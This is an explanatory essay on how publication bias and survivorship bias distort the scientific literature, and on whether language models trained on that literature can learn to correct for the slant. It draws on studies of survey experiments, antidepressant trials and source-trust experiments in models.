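# Publication bias and survivorship in the written record learned by text predictors

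## How does the written record come to overstate success?

A text predictor is a computer model that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers make one by running a neural network over an enormous collection of documents, such as web pages, books, computer code and scientific articles, and adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words that come next. This first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. Given the opening lines of a recipe, it writes the rest of a recipe. Given a single exam question, it may write five more, because exam papers usually contain several questions. The large language models behind chatbots begin as base models. Developers then train them further to answer requests, a stage called post-training, which produces assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Post-training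 can change the base model's biases, so a finding about base models may not hold for assistants.

Conditioning means giving a predictor an opening text so that it predicts what would follow in a document of that kind. Someone who types the name of a medical journal, a title and the word "Abstract" conditions the model on a journal article. They hope the continuation will be more reliable because journal articles are more careful than forum posts. But journal articles are not a fair sample of the studies that scientists carry out, because a study's chance of being published tends to depend on its result. This tendency is called publication bias.

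What the documents contain, what a model infers from them about the world, and what it writes after a particular prompt can all differ. A model could in principle learn from a slanted literature and still allow for the slant. The documents are the best place to start, because researchers have several times compared what was published with what scientists had actually done.

### From an experiment to a training document

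A psychologist might test whether a ten-minute writing exercise raises exam marks and find no statistically significant difference between students who did it and students who didn't. (By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.) This finding is called a null result, and it can be left out of the written record, or altered before it gets there, at half a dozen points.

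A psychologist who finds no effect on exam marks may never write up the study. If she does, she may lead with an outcome that improved, such as attendance, so that the paper reads as a success. She may also soften the result in the abstract with a phrase like "a trend towards improvement". She may then decide not to submit the paper because she expects a rejection. If she does submit it, the editor and reviewers may turn it down, unless the journal has already accepted the study as a registered report, based on its question and methods, before anyone knew the results. Once the paper is published, other authors may not cite it.

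Developers collect training text after studies have been written up, published and cited. A study that nobody wrote up supplies no text, however much the developer collects. A study with a switched outcome supplies a misleading text. A heavily cited study supplies its own text plus a sentence or two in every article that cites it. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that language models inherit from this literature a distorted picture of science in which most experiments succeed. Lee proposes an experiment to test the idea but does not report one, so the paper is evidence about the literature more than about models.

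### The file drawer

*The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) gave the missing studies their usual name. The file drawer holds studies that researchers ran but never published, most of them with null results. In Rosenthal's extreme case, a hundred laboratories test an effect that does not exist, and about five get a significant result by luck. If only those five publish, a reader finds five studies that all wrongly report an effect.

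Rosenthal offered ways to calculate how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion. He also conceded that nobody can tell how many studies in a given area went unreported. Later researchers tried to infer the unpublished results from the published papers, for instance by checking whether small studies report suspiciously large effects, but such methods rest on assumptions about the missing studies. A direct measurement requires a list of studies compiled before their results came in.

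### Survey experiments with a known starting list

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used a list of published and unpublished studies from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS). This programme, funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of American adults. A typical experiment randomly assigns respondents to see different wordings or pictures. Since 2010, TESS has accepted about 23% of proposals. It requires samples large enough to detect a plausible effect, and one survey firm ran nearly all of the experiments. TheSTANDARD objection to comparing published and unpublished studies, that the unpublished ones are simply bad, therefore doesn't apply here.

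The archive held 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for every resulting paper and wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 studies of which they found no trace. They dropped seven studies published as book chapters and 21 whose outcome or findings they couldn't determine, leaving 221. They classed the results as strong (the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses), null (the tests supported few or none) or mixed. The table gives the number of studies in each group. Percentages are of the studies conducted in that row, except in the last column.

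| Result | Conducted | Written up | Published | Published, as a share of those written up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 87 (96%) | 56 (62%) | 64% |
| Mixed | 82 | 72 (88%) | 40 (49%) | 56% |
| Null | 48 | 17 (35%) | 10 (21%) | 59% |

Nearly all of the filtering happened before a paper was written. Researchers never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results. Once they had written a paper, its result did not significantly affect whether it was published, although with only 17 written-up null results the comparison could miss a moderate effect.

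Among the studies conducted, 91 produced strong results and 48 produced null ones, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. Strong results were about 2.95 times as likely to be published, so the ratio in print was 5.6 to 1, or 56 papers to 10. Someone who has only the journals sees only the published ratio. To recover the original one, they would need to know how much more likely strong results were to be published. That depends on the selection rule, the usually unknown rule that determines which outcomes become documents.

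Twenty-six researchers who had left null results unwritten explained why by email. Fifteen thought a null result had no chance of publication, even where they found it interesting; one cited "the discipline's strong preference for p < .05". Nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two cases are the most troubling because only the weaker studies entered the record. After null results in their TESS experiments, both researchers eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses with data from smaller convenience samples (whoever was easy to recruit).

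One weakness in the design is that Franco and colleagues coded each result as its investigators had framed it, rather than reanalysing the data. The coders agreed about 90% of the time, but they worked from finished papers for some studies and from emails or notes on the TESS website for others. Researchers have reasons to present a middling result as a strong one in a manuscript, but not when explaining why they abandoned a project. That would exaggerate the link between a study's result and whether it was written up. Franco and colleagues tested how much misclassification would overturn their finding and reported that even unrealistic rates did not.

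Other evidence also suggests that null results are often lost early, before researchers submit them to a journal. In a Springer Nature survey of more than 11,000 researchers at the end of 2024, described in *What 11,000 researchers said about null results*, 85% thought it important to share null results. Of those who had produced some, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. The sharing and submission figures rely on respondents' memories, and researchers who care about null results may have been more likely to respond.

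Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) studied submissions to an economics journal, including the ones it rejected. Test results already bunched suspiciously around the significance thresholds when manuscripts arrived. Reviewers favoured significant results, but editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers without review, and the process as a whole changed the distribution little. Journals may still be partly responsible, because authors who withhold a null result are often guessing at what editors want. Such guesses can keep null results out of the submissions even if editors never reject any.

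### The same drug trials in two archives

In medicine, a drug regulator's records provide a different kind of starting list. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it means to use in its application. It must also state its methods of analysis in advance and later submit the raw data. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched journals for the same trials.

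The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues read as positive, and three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) were apparently successful, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files.

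The 11 converted trials show that a trial can be published in a way that hides its null result. In each, the drug did not significantly beat placebo on the outcome the company had named beforehand. Nine of the articles left that outcome out, and two played it down in favour of a better-looking one.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much publication inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. They expressed effect size as the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA files, 0.37 across the published trials using the FDA's figures, and 0.41 using the figures in the journal articles. So leaving out unpublished trials added roughly 0.06, and the way the articles reported the published trials added another 0.04. For individual drugs, the total inflation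 ranged from 11% to 69%.

Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials, though by less than in the journal articles. They could not tell whether companies had withheld papers or journals had rejected them. They also left out articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had probably been reported in those articles.

For the eight older drugs, Turner and colleagues used paper copies of FDA reviews that other colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews of the four newer drugs were on the FDA's website. Some of the evidence missing from journals is therefore public text that a developer could collect for training. However, it is in statistical reviews, which are a different kind of document from the articles that a journal-style prompt elicits.

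### Abstracts and citations

de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, took the same 74 trials, added 31 of newer antidepressants, and followed all 105 through every later stage. The FDA had judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. In print there were 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 became positive through omitted or switched outcomes, leaving 15 that reported a disappointing main result.

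The wording of most of the 15 articles also made the drug look better than the results justified. Five had abstracts that concluded the drug worked despite the results. One of these reported a non-significant main result (p = 0.10) but still described an effect of fluoxetine, the drug in Prozac, "significantly more marked than the effect produced by placebo". Five more used milder spin, such as remarking that the drug did numerically better, and one with no abstract described a "trend for efficacy" in its discussion. That leaves four of the 77 articles that made it plain to readers that the drug had done no better than placebo in that trial.

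Other scientists then cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones, with 92 citations against 32. Negative trials with clearly negative abstracts were cited least, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

De Vries and colleagues found much the same pattern in research on psychotherapy, where no company stands to gain from a patent, so drug companies don't seem to explain all of it. Of 55 psychotherapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 13 stayed unpublished, and these had markedly smaller effects than the rest. An earlier analysis had counted 49 of a separate set of 142 papers as negative, but only 12 abstracts concluded that therapy was no better than the comparison treatment.

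The antidepressant record has improved since. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials were published accurately, as were seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The inflation in effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Rules introduced from 2005 onwards that require companies to register trials and report results are a likely reason, but the two groups of drugs come from different decades and differ in other ways too. The newer trials, for example, were about three times as large. The older articles are still available, and a collection of medical text contains both generations.

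### How high should the success rate be?

Positive results also predominate across science more broadly. For *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli (2010) searched 10,837 journals for papers whose authors said they had tested a hypothesis, and sampled 2,434 of them. In 84% of these papers, the authors reported full or partial support. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. In a later study of more than 4,600 papers, *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012), Fanelli found that the share had risen over time. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* gives the share as 70% in 1990 and 86% in 2007, and adds that the number of negative papers had not fallen, because the total number of papers had grown.

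These counts do not include the total number of tests that were run. A high success rate could mean that failures go unpublished. It could also mean that scientists choose their hypotheses well, running pilot studies and dropping hopeless ideas before a proper test. Fanelli listed this among the possible explanations, but the ordering of the fields is some evidence against it. Psychology experiments tend to be noisier and smaller than those in physics or chemistry, so a psychologist with an equally good hypothesis should miss the effect more often, yet psychologists reported more successes. Either their hypotheses were true more often, perhaps because they asked shallower questions, or their testing and reporting were more lenient. Fanelli's data cannot distinguish between these two explanations, or rule out that astronomers and psychologists use the phrase "test the hypothesis" on different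 occasions. Fanelli also coded the papers alone, knowing which field each came from.

For the TESS experiments, the total number run is known, and the results support the objection more than one might expect. If strong and mixed results together are treated as equivalent to Fanelli's "full or partial support", an imperfect match, then 78% of the experiments were successes before any filtering, compared with 91% of the published ones. Most of the high success rate was therefore there from the start. Filtering still cut the share of failures by more than half, from 22% to 9%, which is a serious error for anyone trying to learn how often such experiments fail. The distortion was greater in the antidepressant trials, where the share of failures fell from 49% to 6%.

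Success rates and effect sizes can also differ in how much bias they show. Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017), in *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, examined 3,042 meta-analyses, studies that pool earlier results on one question, from across the sciences. Patterns that would indicate bias varied widely between fields and were fairly small on average. The consistent exceptions were small studies, early studies and highly cited studies, which tended to overestimate effects, while work outside peer-reviewed journals tended to report smaller effects. This is good evidence against assuming that every literature is as biased as the antidepressant literature. The evidence is limited, however, because a meta-analysis can include a thesis or a conference paper but can hardly include an experiment that nobody wrote up, and most of the null results in the TESS archive were never written up.

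Attempts to put one number on the problem need similar care. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that survive replication (a new study repeating the old one). Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36% for psychology and offers the resulting gap of 0.56 as a rough order of magnitude. Because both shares count only published hypotheses, the gap measures overclaiming within the literature, and a field with a gap of zero could still have many unpublished null results. A failed replication is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a repeat study that is too small can miss a true effect.

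### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that lasted or succeeded. For example, 100 investment funds might open in the same year. Ten years later, 60 are still open and have earned 8% a year on average, while the other 40 earned 1% a year and closed. Someone who looks up the funds on sale at that point will conclude that funds of this type earn 8% a year, but the average across all 100 is 5.2%.

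The estimate in this example is wrong even though no fund hid a bad result, because the forty closed funds are no longer there to look up. Survivorship bias affects which people and projects remain to be reported on, while publication bias filters reports by their result. The psychologist with the failed writing exercise, for example, still has her job and her other papers, and only one report is missing.

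Publication bias and survivorship need different remedies. A register of experiments can reveal unpublished studies, as the TESS archive did, because it lists studies regardless of their results. Correcting for survivorship requires a list of everyone who made an attempt, including those who gave up, and for most human undertakings nobody keeps one. When both biases affect the same field, correcting one leaves the other in place. A laboratory that closes after a run of failures may have published all of them, but a later survey of how working laboratories succeed would still omit it.

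## Can a predictor of biased documents hold unbiased beliefs about the world?

A reader who knows that failed drug trials often go unpublished will assume that the true success rate is lower than the one in the journals. A text predictor might make the same correction, but it is hard to tell from its output, because the best continuation of a journal article has the same bias as other journal articles.

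A model's "belief" here means only the estimate of some fact that best accounts for the model's behaviour across many tasks, such as answering questions about a drug, forecasting a new trial of it and planning a patient's treatment. In this sense, a model could believe that a drug is useless and still write an abstract in which the drug works when given the header of a medical journal.

### The world, the selection rule and the text

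Suppose the world could be in any of several states. In one the drug works, in another it doesn't. Write P(w) for the probability of state w, P(d | w) for the probability that someone in that state of the world writes document d, and s(d, w) for the probability that d then gets past the selection rule and into the training collection. The chance of meeting d in the collection is proportional to

P(w) × P(d | w) × s(d, w), added up over every state w.

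The probability of an abstract reporting that a drug succeeded includes both the possibility that the drug works and the possibility that it doesn't, but a trial produced a positive result by chance that was published because it was positive.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining in much this way. It compares the collection of training text to a camera, meaning any process that turns the world into data. For a language model, the camera includes everything from what people put on the internet to how developers scrape and filter it. A good predictor then has to model both the world and the camera. The paper offers this as one way to think about language models and lists several alternatives, including "a loose collection of heuristics". Training doesn't force a neural network to represent the world and the selection rule in separate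 components. The argument for expecting some such separation is based on what prediction rewards, which is easiest to show with a numerical example.

### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with one study each. A study gives a positive result 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true (the study's power) and 5% of the time when it is false. Journals publish every positive result and one in ten null results.

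| Result | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 45 | 125 | 125 |
| Null | 20 | 855 | 875 | about 88 |

Only 12.5% of the studies are positive, but about 59% of the papers are. Still, 80 of the 125 positive papers (64%) are right, and that share would be the same if journals published everything. In this field, s depends only on the result, so a positive study has the same chance of publication whether its hypothesis is true or false. The filter therefore multiplies both sides of the formula by the same factor, which cancels when a reader compares the two possibilities.

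That is reassuring only for a reader who already knows that 10% of the hypotheses are true, and the filter hides this base rate. A reader who mistook 59% for the success rate of all the studies would infer that 72% of hypotheses are true, since 72% × 80% plus 28% × 5% is about 59%. That reader would then conclude that a positive paper is right 98% of the time.

Training penalises a predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. A predictor with a perfect model of the field but no model of the filter would give each paper a 12.5% chance of being positive. Its average penalty for predicting a paper's result would be 1.84 bits, where one bit is the penalty for giving the correct result a probability of one half. A predictor that also modelled the filter would give each paper a 59% chance of being positive, and its average penalty would be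 0.98 bits. Training therefore strongly favours learning the filter's effects.

However, a third predictor that only counted papers would also have a loss of 0.98 bits, without modelling what produced the count. Separating the facts from the selection rule improves prediction only when the text includes other documents about the same hypotheses. After a positive paper, a second study of the same design will be positive 53% of the time in this field, whereas the reader who is 98% sure of positive papers would expect 78%. Replication reports, regulators' reviews and news of abandoned products each have their own selection rule. A predictor can do well on all of them by estimating the facts once and learning how each kind of document distorts them, or it could learn a separate set of patterns for each kind. Experiments are needed to find out which of these a real network does.

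Whatever a predictor believes about the world, the text it writes reflects the bias in the documents. Given the header of a journal in this field, a perfect predictor reports a positive result 59% of the time. Training would correct a predictor that reported one 12.5% of the time, so better prediction will never remove the bias from a simulated abstract. Asking a direct question doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. Given the question "What share of studies in this field find an effect?", a base model predicts the answer that would follow in a document containing it, and the document's writer may have taken the figure from the journals.

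### Twenty teams

Now suppose 20 teams test each hypothesis independently, and journals publish only positive results. If a hypothesis is true, at least one team is practically certain to get a positive result. If it is false, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64% (the match with the earlier 64% is a coincidence). So all 100 true hypotheses get a positive paper, and so do about 577 of the 900 false ones. A hypothesis with a positive paper is therefore about 15% likely to be true, only slightly above the initial 10%.

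A reader who could count the positive papers on each hypothesis would do much better. A true hypothesis collects 16 on average and a false one collects 1, so a lone positive result on a much-studied question would suggest that the hypothesis is false. But journals like new findings. If they publish only the first positive result on each hypothesis, every hypothesis has one paper or none, as in a field with one team per hypothesis and no published null results. Positive papers are right 64% of the time in the one-team field and 15% of the time in the field with twenty teams per hypothesis. A paper may not show which field it came from, and its author may not know that nineteen other teams tested the same hypothesis.

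Many papers together can contain evidence that no single paper does. When a hypothesis is false, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so one in five is below 0.01. When it is true and power is 80%, nearly three in four are. With ordinary two-sided tests, about 54% of the papers in the one-team field would have p-values below 0.01, against 28% in the twenty-team field. The p-values distinguish the fields only if authors report them exactly and have not adjusted their analyses until one gave a significant result. If the papers state only that a result was significant, the text from the two fields is the same, and a predictor could not learn from any amount of it which field it was reading about.

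### What gives the selection rule away

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. A selection rule is often not identified from a simple list of published conclusions. Andrews and Kasy, in *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019), worked out when richer data would be enough. In their basic model, each study's result is a true effect plus sampling error, and the study's probability of being published depends on that result. They set out to recover this probability for every possible result.

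The simplest sign of selective publication is a gap in results just below the significance threshold. Sampling error blurs results, so the distribution of test statistics across many studies should be smooth. Under the basic model, if there are ten times as many results just above the threshold as just below it, then authors and journals together were ten times as likely to publish the higher ones. A researcher who pushes a result over the threshold produces a similar gap, but the model largely assumes this doesn't happen. It does cover a researcher who runs many independent analyses and submits only the significant ones.

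Replications provide a second clue. Suppose a new team repeats every published study with the same protocol on a fresh sample from the same population. Without selection, the original and the repeat are two draws from the same source, so a high original result with a low repeat should be as common as the reverse. Any imbalance comes from selection. In the field of 1,000 hypotheses, about 59 published positives would turn null on repetition and about 6 published nulls would turn positive. The ratio is ten to one because the field's journals are ten times as likely to publish a positive result as a null one.

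This works only if selection acts on the original result and not on the replication. Andrews and Kasy think this is plausible for systematic replication projects, but it fails if people publish replications mainly when those replications debunk the original result. The basic version also assumes that publication depends only on the reported result. When the original study and the replication differ in size, as they usually do, the method also requires normally distributed estimates with known precision.

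The replication rate is an unreliable guide to selective publication. In the thousand-hypothesis field, 53% of positive papers would replicate whether journals published a tenth of the null results or all of them. Andrews and Kasy point out more generally that the replication rate can be low without any publication bias, because it depends on how many effects are real and how large they are.

If nobody has run replications, differences in precision between studies can take their place. A small study measures the same thing as a large one with more noise, so the distribution of small-study results should match that of large-study results with noise added. Publication bias changes this relationship because small studies need large estimates to reach significance, and their modest estimates go unpublished. This method assumes that true effects are unrelated to a study's precision, that estimates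 are normally distributed, and that selection depends on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. The first assumption can easily fail, because researchers who expect a subtle effect may plan a bigger study, and then small studies will report larger effects even without publication bias. Meta-analysts often run a simpler check, a regression of results on standard errors. Andrews and Kasy found that it can detect selection under the same assumptions, although it misses some kinds and does not give a trustworthy corrected estimate.

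Both methods recover the selection rule only "up to scale". They can show that significant results are ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, but not whether the probabilities are 100% and 10% or 10% and 1%. The relative figure is enough to correct the published estimates, but the number of unpublished studies remains unknown unless a registry lists them.

The replication method, applied to large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology, suggested that results significant at the 5% level were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The method based on precision gave similar estimates. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. For mass deworming and children's weight, the estimate implied that insignificant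 results were more likely to be published, but it was too noisy to rule out no selection.

The twenty-team field is difficult even for these methods. When journals accept only the first positive result on a hypothesis, a given positive result is less likely to be published if the hypothesis is true, because rival teams are more likely to have found one already. Publication then depends on the truth as well as on the reported result. Andrews and Kasy show that researchers can still use replications to learn how published results are distributed around each true effect. But they can no longer learn how common true effects were among all the studies conducted, because a field with few true hypotheses and a field that seldom publishes studies of them can produce the same data.

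All of these clues are available in text, since articles print p-values and standard errors, and replication reports and registry entries are themselves documents. A predictor could in principle learn the selection rule from them, much as Andrews and Kasy did. It would have to combine evidence scattered over many thousands of documents, and training would reward this only through slightly better predictions of the next word.

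### Do models learn which sources to trust?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) reported the first clear experiment on this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, then further trained Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on texts about them. Some texts were definitions, for example that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. Every definition carried one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data, and definitions with the second never did.

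Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without any questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had carried the tag with the good record. The tags had no meaning of their own, so only the earlier training could explain the difference. The effect was small but statistically clear, first became noticeable at about one billion parameters, and grew with model size. It also depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect. At 95%, the tag had more effect than whether a definition agreed with the answers the model had trained on.

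The model learned more from some texts than from others, depending on the track record of each text's source. A predictor would need roughly this ability to discount a slanted literature. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a later paper on how models combine facts from separate training documents, interprets this result the same way as its own: the model infers a hidden cause, here the source's reliability, from its consequences. Krasheninnikov and colleagues were more cautious. They had no conclusive explanation and had used only toy data. One result is also hard to square with a simple explanation based on trust. When they asked the model to name the person behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag.

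Later work has been less encouraging. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, on 40,000 generated documents that all supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. In separate variations, they attributed the documents to well-known people and institutions, attributed them to invented ones, or removed every affiliation. These changes made no difference to how firmly the model adopted the claim. The documents' consistency and directness in stating the claim mattered far more. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

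Explicit warnings inside a document can also fail to make a model treat its contents as false. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents whose opening and closing passages labelled the contents untrue. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Across four sets of claims, the trained models identified the material as fictional only about 9% of the time. For the Sheeran claim, the figure was 22% with or without the warnings. Penman then trained an additional network to alter each document's updates to the model's weights, which raised the overall figure to about 91%. The model could therefore store the content as fiction, but ordinary training on labelled text did not make it do so.

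The experiments may disagree because only the tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues helped the model predict other text. Answers elsewhere in their training data agreed with one source and contradicted the other. In the later experiments, nothing else in the new training data depended on whether the institution was famous or the warning was true. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Its models were fine-tuned with an annotation marking the supposedly correct answer, and the more often the annotation had been right in training, the more often they followed it, even when it was misleading. If this explanation is right, a predictor will learn to discount journal articles to the extent that other training text shows them to be wrong. Failed replications and regulators' reviews show that some articles are wrong, but no such text exists for most published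 findings.

Knowing where a text comes from helps prediction. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each document's web address during pretraining did as well on a set of nine tests after 60 billion tokens (word fragments) as a standard model did after 100 billion. Supplying a score for the document's educational quality did not noticeably speed up learning. A web address carries information about style, subject and audience as well as accuracy, so the result does not show that the model had learned which sites are accurate. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with source information were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt.

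Publication bias also differs from ordinary error in that it pushes in one direction, and this may matter to a learner. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced the frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the relevant probability. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the preference vanished in nearly every test, including tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters. When solutions following the false rule outnumbered correct ones 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons.

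Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and a wrong rule of arithmetic is very different from a missing null result. Still, it would be rash to assume that errors in the literature cancel out in training. Random mistakes might, but published effects tend to be too large, and learning this pattern would improve a predictor's predictions.

### Weighing a source in the prompt

A source can also appear in a model's prompt, as when an assistant searches the web. The model's weights don't change in this case, so these experiments test whether it uses what it has learned about sources, not how it learned it. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure, and measured how far they shifted their answers toward it. The 132 sites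 varied in popularity and in how reliable outside raters judged them to be. The models were close to chance at shifting their answers further for the more reliable site. Popularity had about twice as much effect as reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models did no better, but the newest one tested was GPT-5, which is now several generations old.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) draws on that work to distinguish two kinds of failure. A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge correctly but fail to use the judgement. Ashkinaze and colleagues got better results with simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source before answering, which suggests that some of the failure was of the second kind.

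Other experiments stated the source's accuracy in the prompt, so the model didn't have to judge it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models followed a source's wrong answer more often as its stated record improved, which is the right direction of change. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found that the response to stated reliability varied greatly between models. Google's Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time at 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4 changed little, and Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability at similar rates.

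A model can respond to a source's stated reliability without using it properly. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess and should change nothing, while a source that is never right is evidence against whatever it picks. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compared two models with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and found that both moved substantially towards the source's answer at a stated reliability of 25% and even at 0%. Simply having an answer in the prompt seems to have pulled them towards it. The same effect could keep a model from correctly allowing for the bias of an article in its prompt.

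### Getting a model to state what it has inferred

Suppose a model has inferred from p-values, replication reports and other evidence that a celebrated effect is probably not real. A user who wants to know this still has to get the model to output it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the general problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, using an example from an earlier report by Christiano and colleagues. A predictor forecasts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In one future, the diamond stays where it is. In another, a thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the picture looks the same. The predictor may represent these futures differently internally, but a user cannot tell from the forecast picture which one it considers more likely.

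Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt can condition a predictor only on observations, never directly on facts. In scientific text, the observation is the journal article and the fact is whether the hypothesis is true. A user can begin the text with a registry number or the words "the true effect is", but someone might have written either one for reasons unconnected with the truth. Even a web address attached to a training document is an observation that somebody could fake.

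Training an assistant to answer honestly won't solve this problem if its answers are marked against the biased literature. Suppose a developer trained a model on questions about the twenty-team field and took the answer key from the journals. The key would list all 677 hypotheses with a positive paper as true. A model that correctly inferred that only about 15% of them were true, and so answered "probably not" each time, would be marked wrong on every question, while a model that repeated the journals would get full marks. To reward the first model, the developer would need answers from outside the biased literature, but only for enough questions to teach a general habit of reporting what it infers.

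Telling the model to be candid has also had little effect in experiments so far. Slocum and colleagues told their trained models that the training had included something false and asked what they "actually" believed. This lowered the rate of false answers only slightly, except for the most outlandish claims. It worked much better on models that had received the falsehood only in a prompt. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) likewise found that models' preferences for particular sources persisted when prompts told them to set those preferences aside.

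Another approach is to read the network's internal activity instead of its output. Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using that activity. Implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world stood out from genuine knowledge, while plausible ones often looked much the same. The inflated effect sizes in the antidepressant literature are also false but plausible. A classifier can recover a better estimate only if the network has formed one, and in these experiments the models had probably adopted the false claim outright and held no competing belief for a classifier to find.

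When a model repeats the effect reported in journals, an outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether it never corrected for publication bias or made the correction and then wrote what such a document usually contains. A caveat such as "the true effect may be smaller" is also ambiguous, because warnings about publication bias are common in scientific writing and the model might only be reproducing a stock sentence. A better test is whether the model adjusts its estimates by the right amount where the selection rule is known, for example whether it reduces the published effects of older antidepressants about twice as much as those of newer ones.

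## Do today's language models expect too many positive results?

A forecaster who trusted the journals completely would predict effects that were too large and expect too many hypotheses to succeed. Researchers have looked for both errors in current language models. In some tests the models overestimate, but in others they underestimate the probability of success, and several of the results have explanations that don't involve publication bias. Nearly all the models tested are assistants, so post-training is another possible cause.

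### Simulated survey participants

The clearest exaggeration appears in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They circulated it as a working paper in 2024, and *Nature* published a revised version, with Ashokkumar as first author, in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, many of them from TESS, the programme whose null results Franco and colleagues had traced. All 70 were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data.

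Hewitt and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer each survey as a representative sample of Americans would, under each version of the experiment. They took the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect, rather than asking GPT-4 to forecast the effect directly. In the working paper, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. The 2026 version also included 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once. Correlations for these were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

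A correlation measures how well predictions track results, and it would stay the same if every prediction doubled. GPT-4's predicted effects were systematically too large. The best correction in the working paper was to multiply them by 0.56, which turns a predicted shift of 10 points into 5.6. Part of this correction may only reflect noise, since random errors in predictions also push the best multiplier below one. But if such errors explained all the disagreement between predictions and results, the multiplier would be about 0.72 (the square of the 0.85 correlation). The lower figure suggests that GPT-4 overestimated the effects by more than noise alone would explain.

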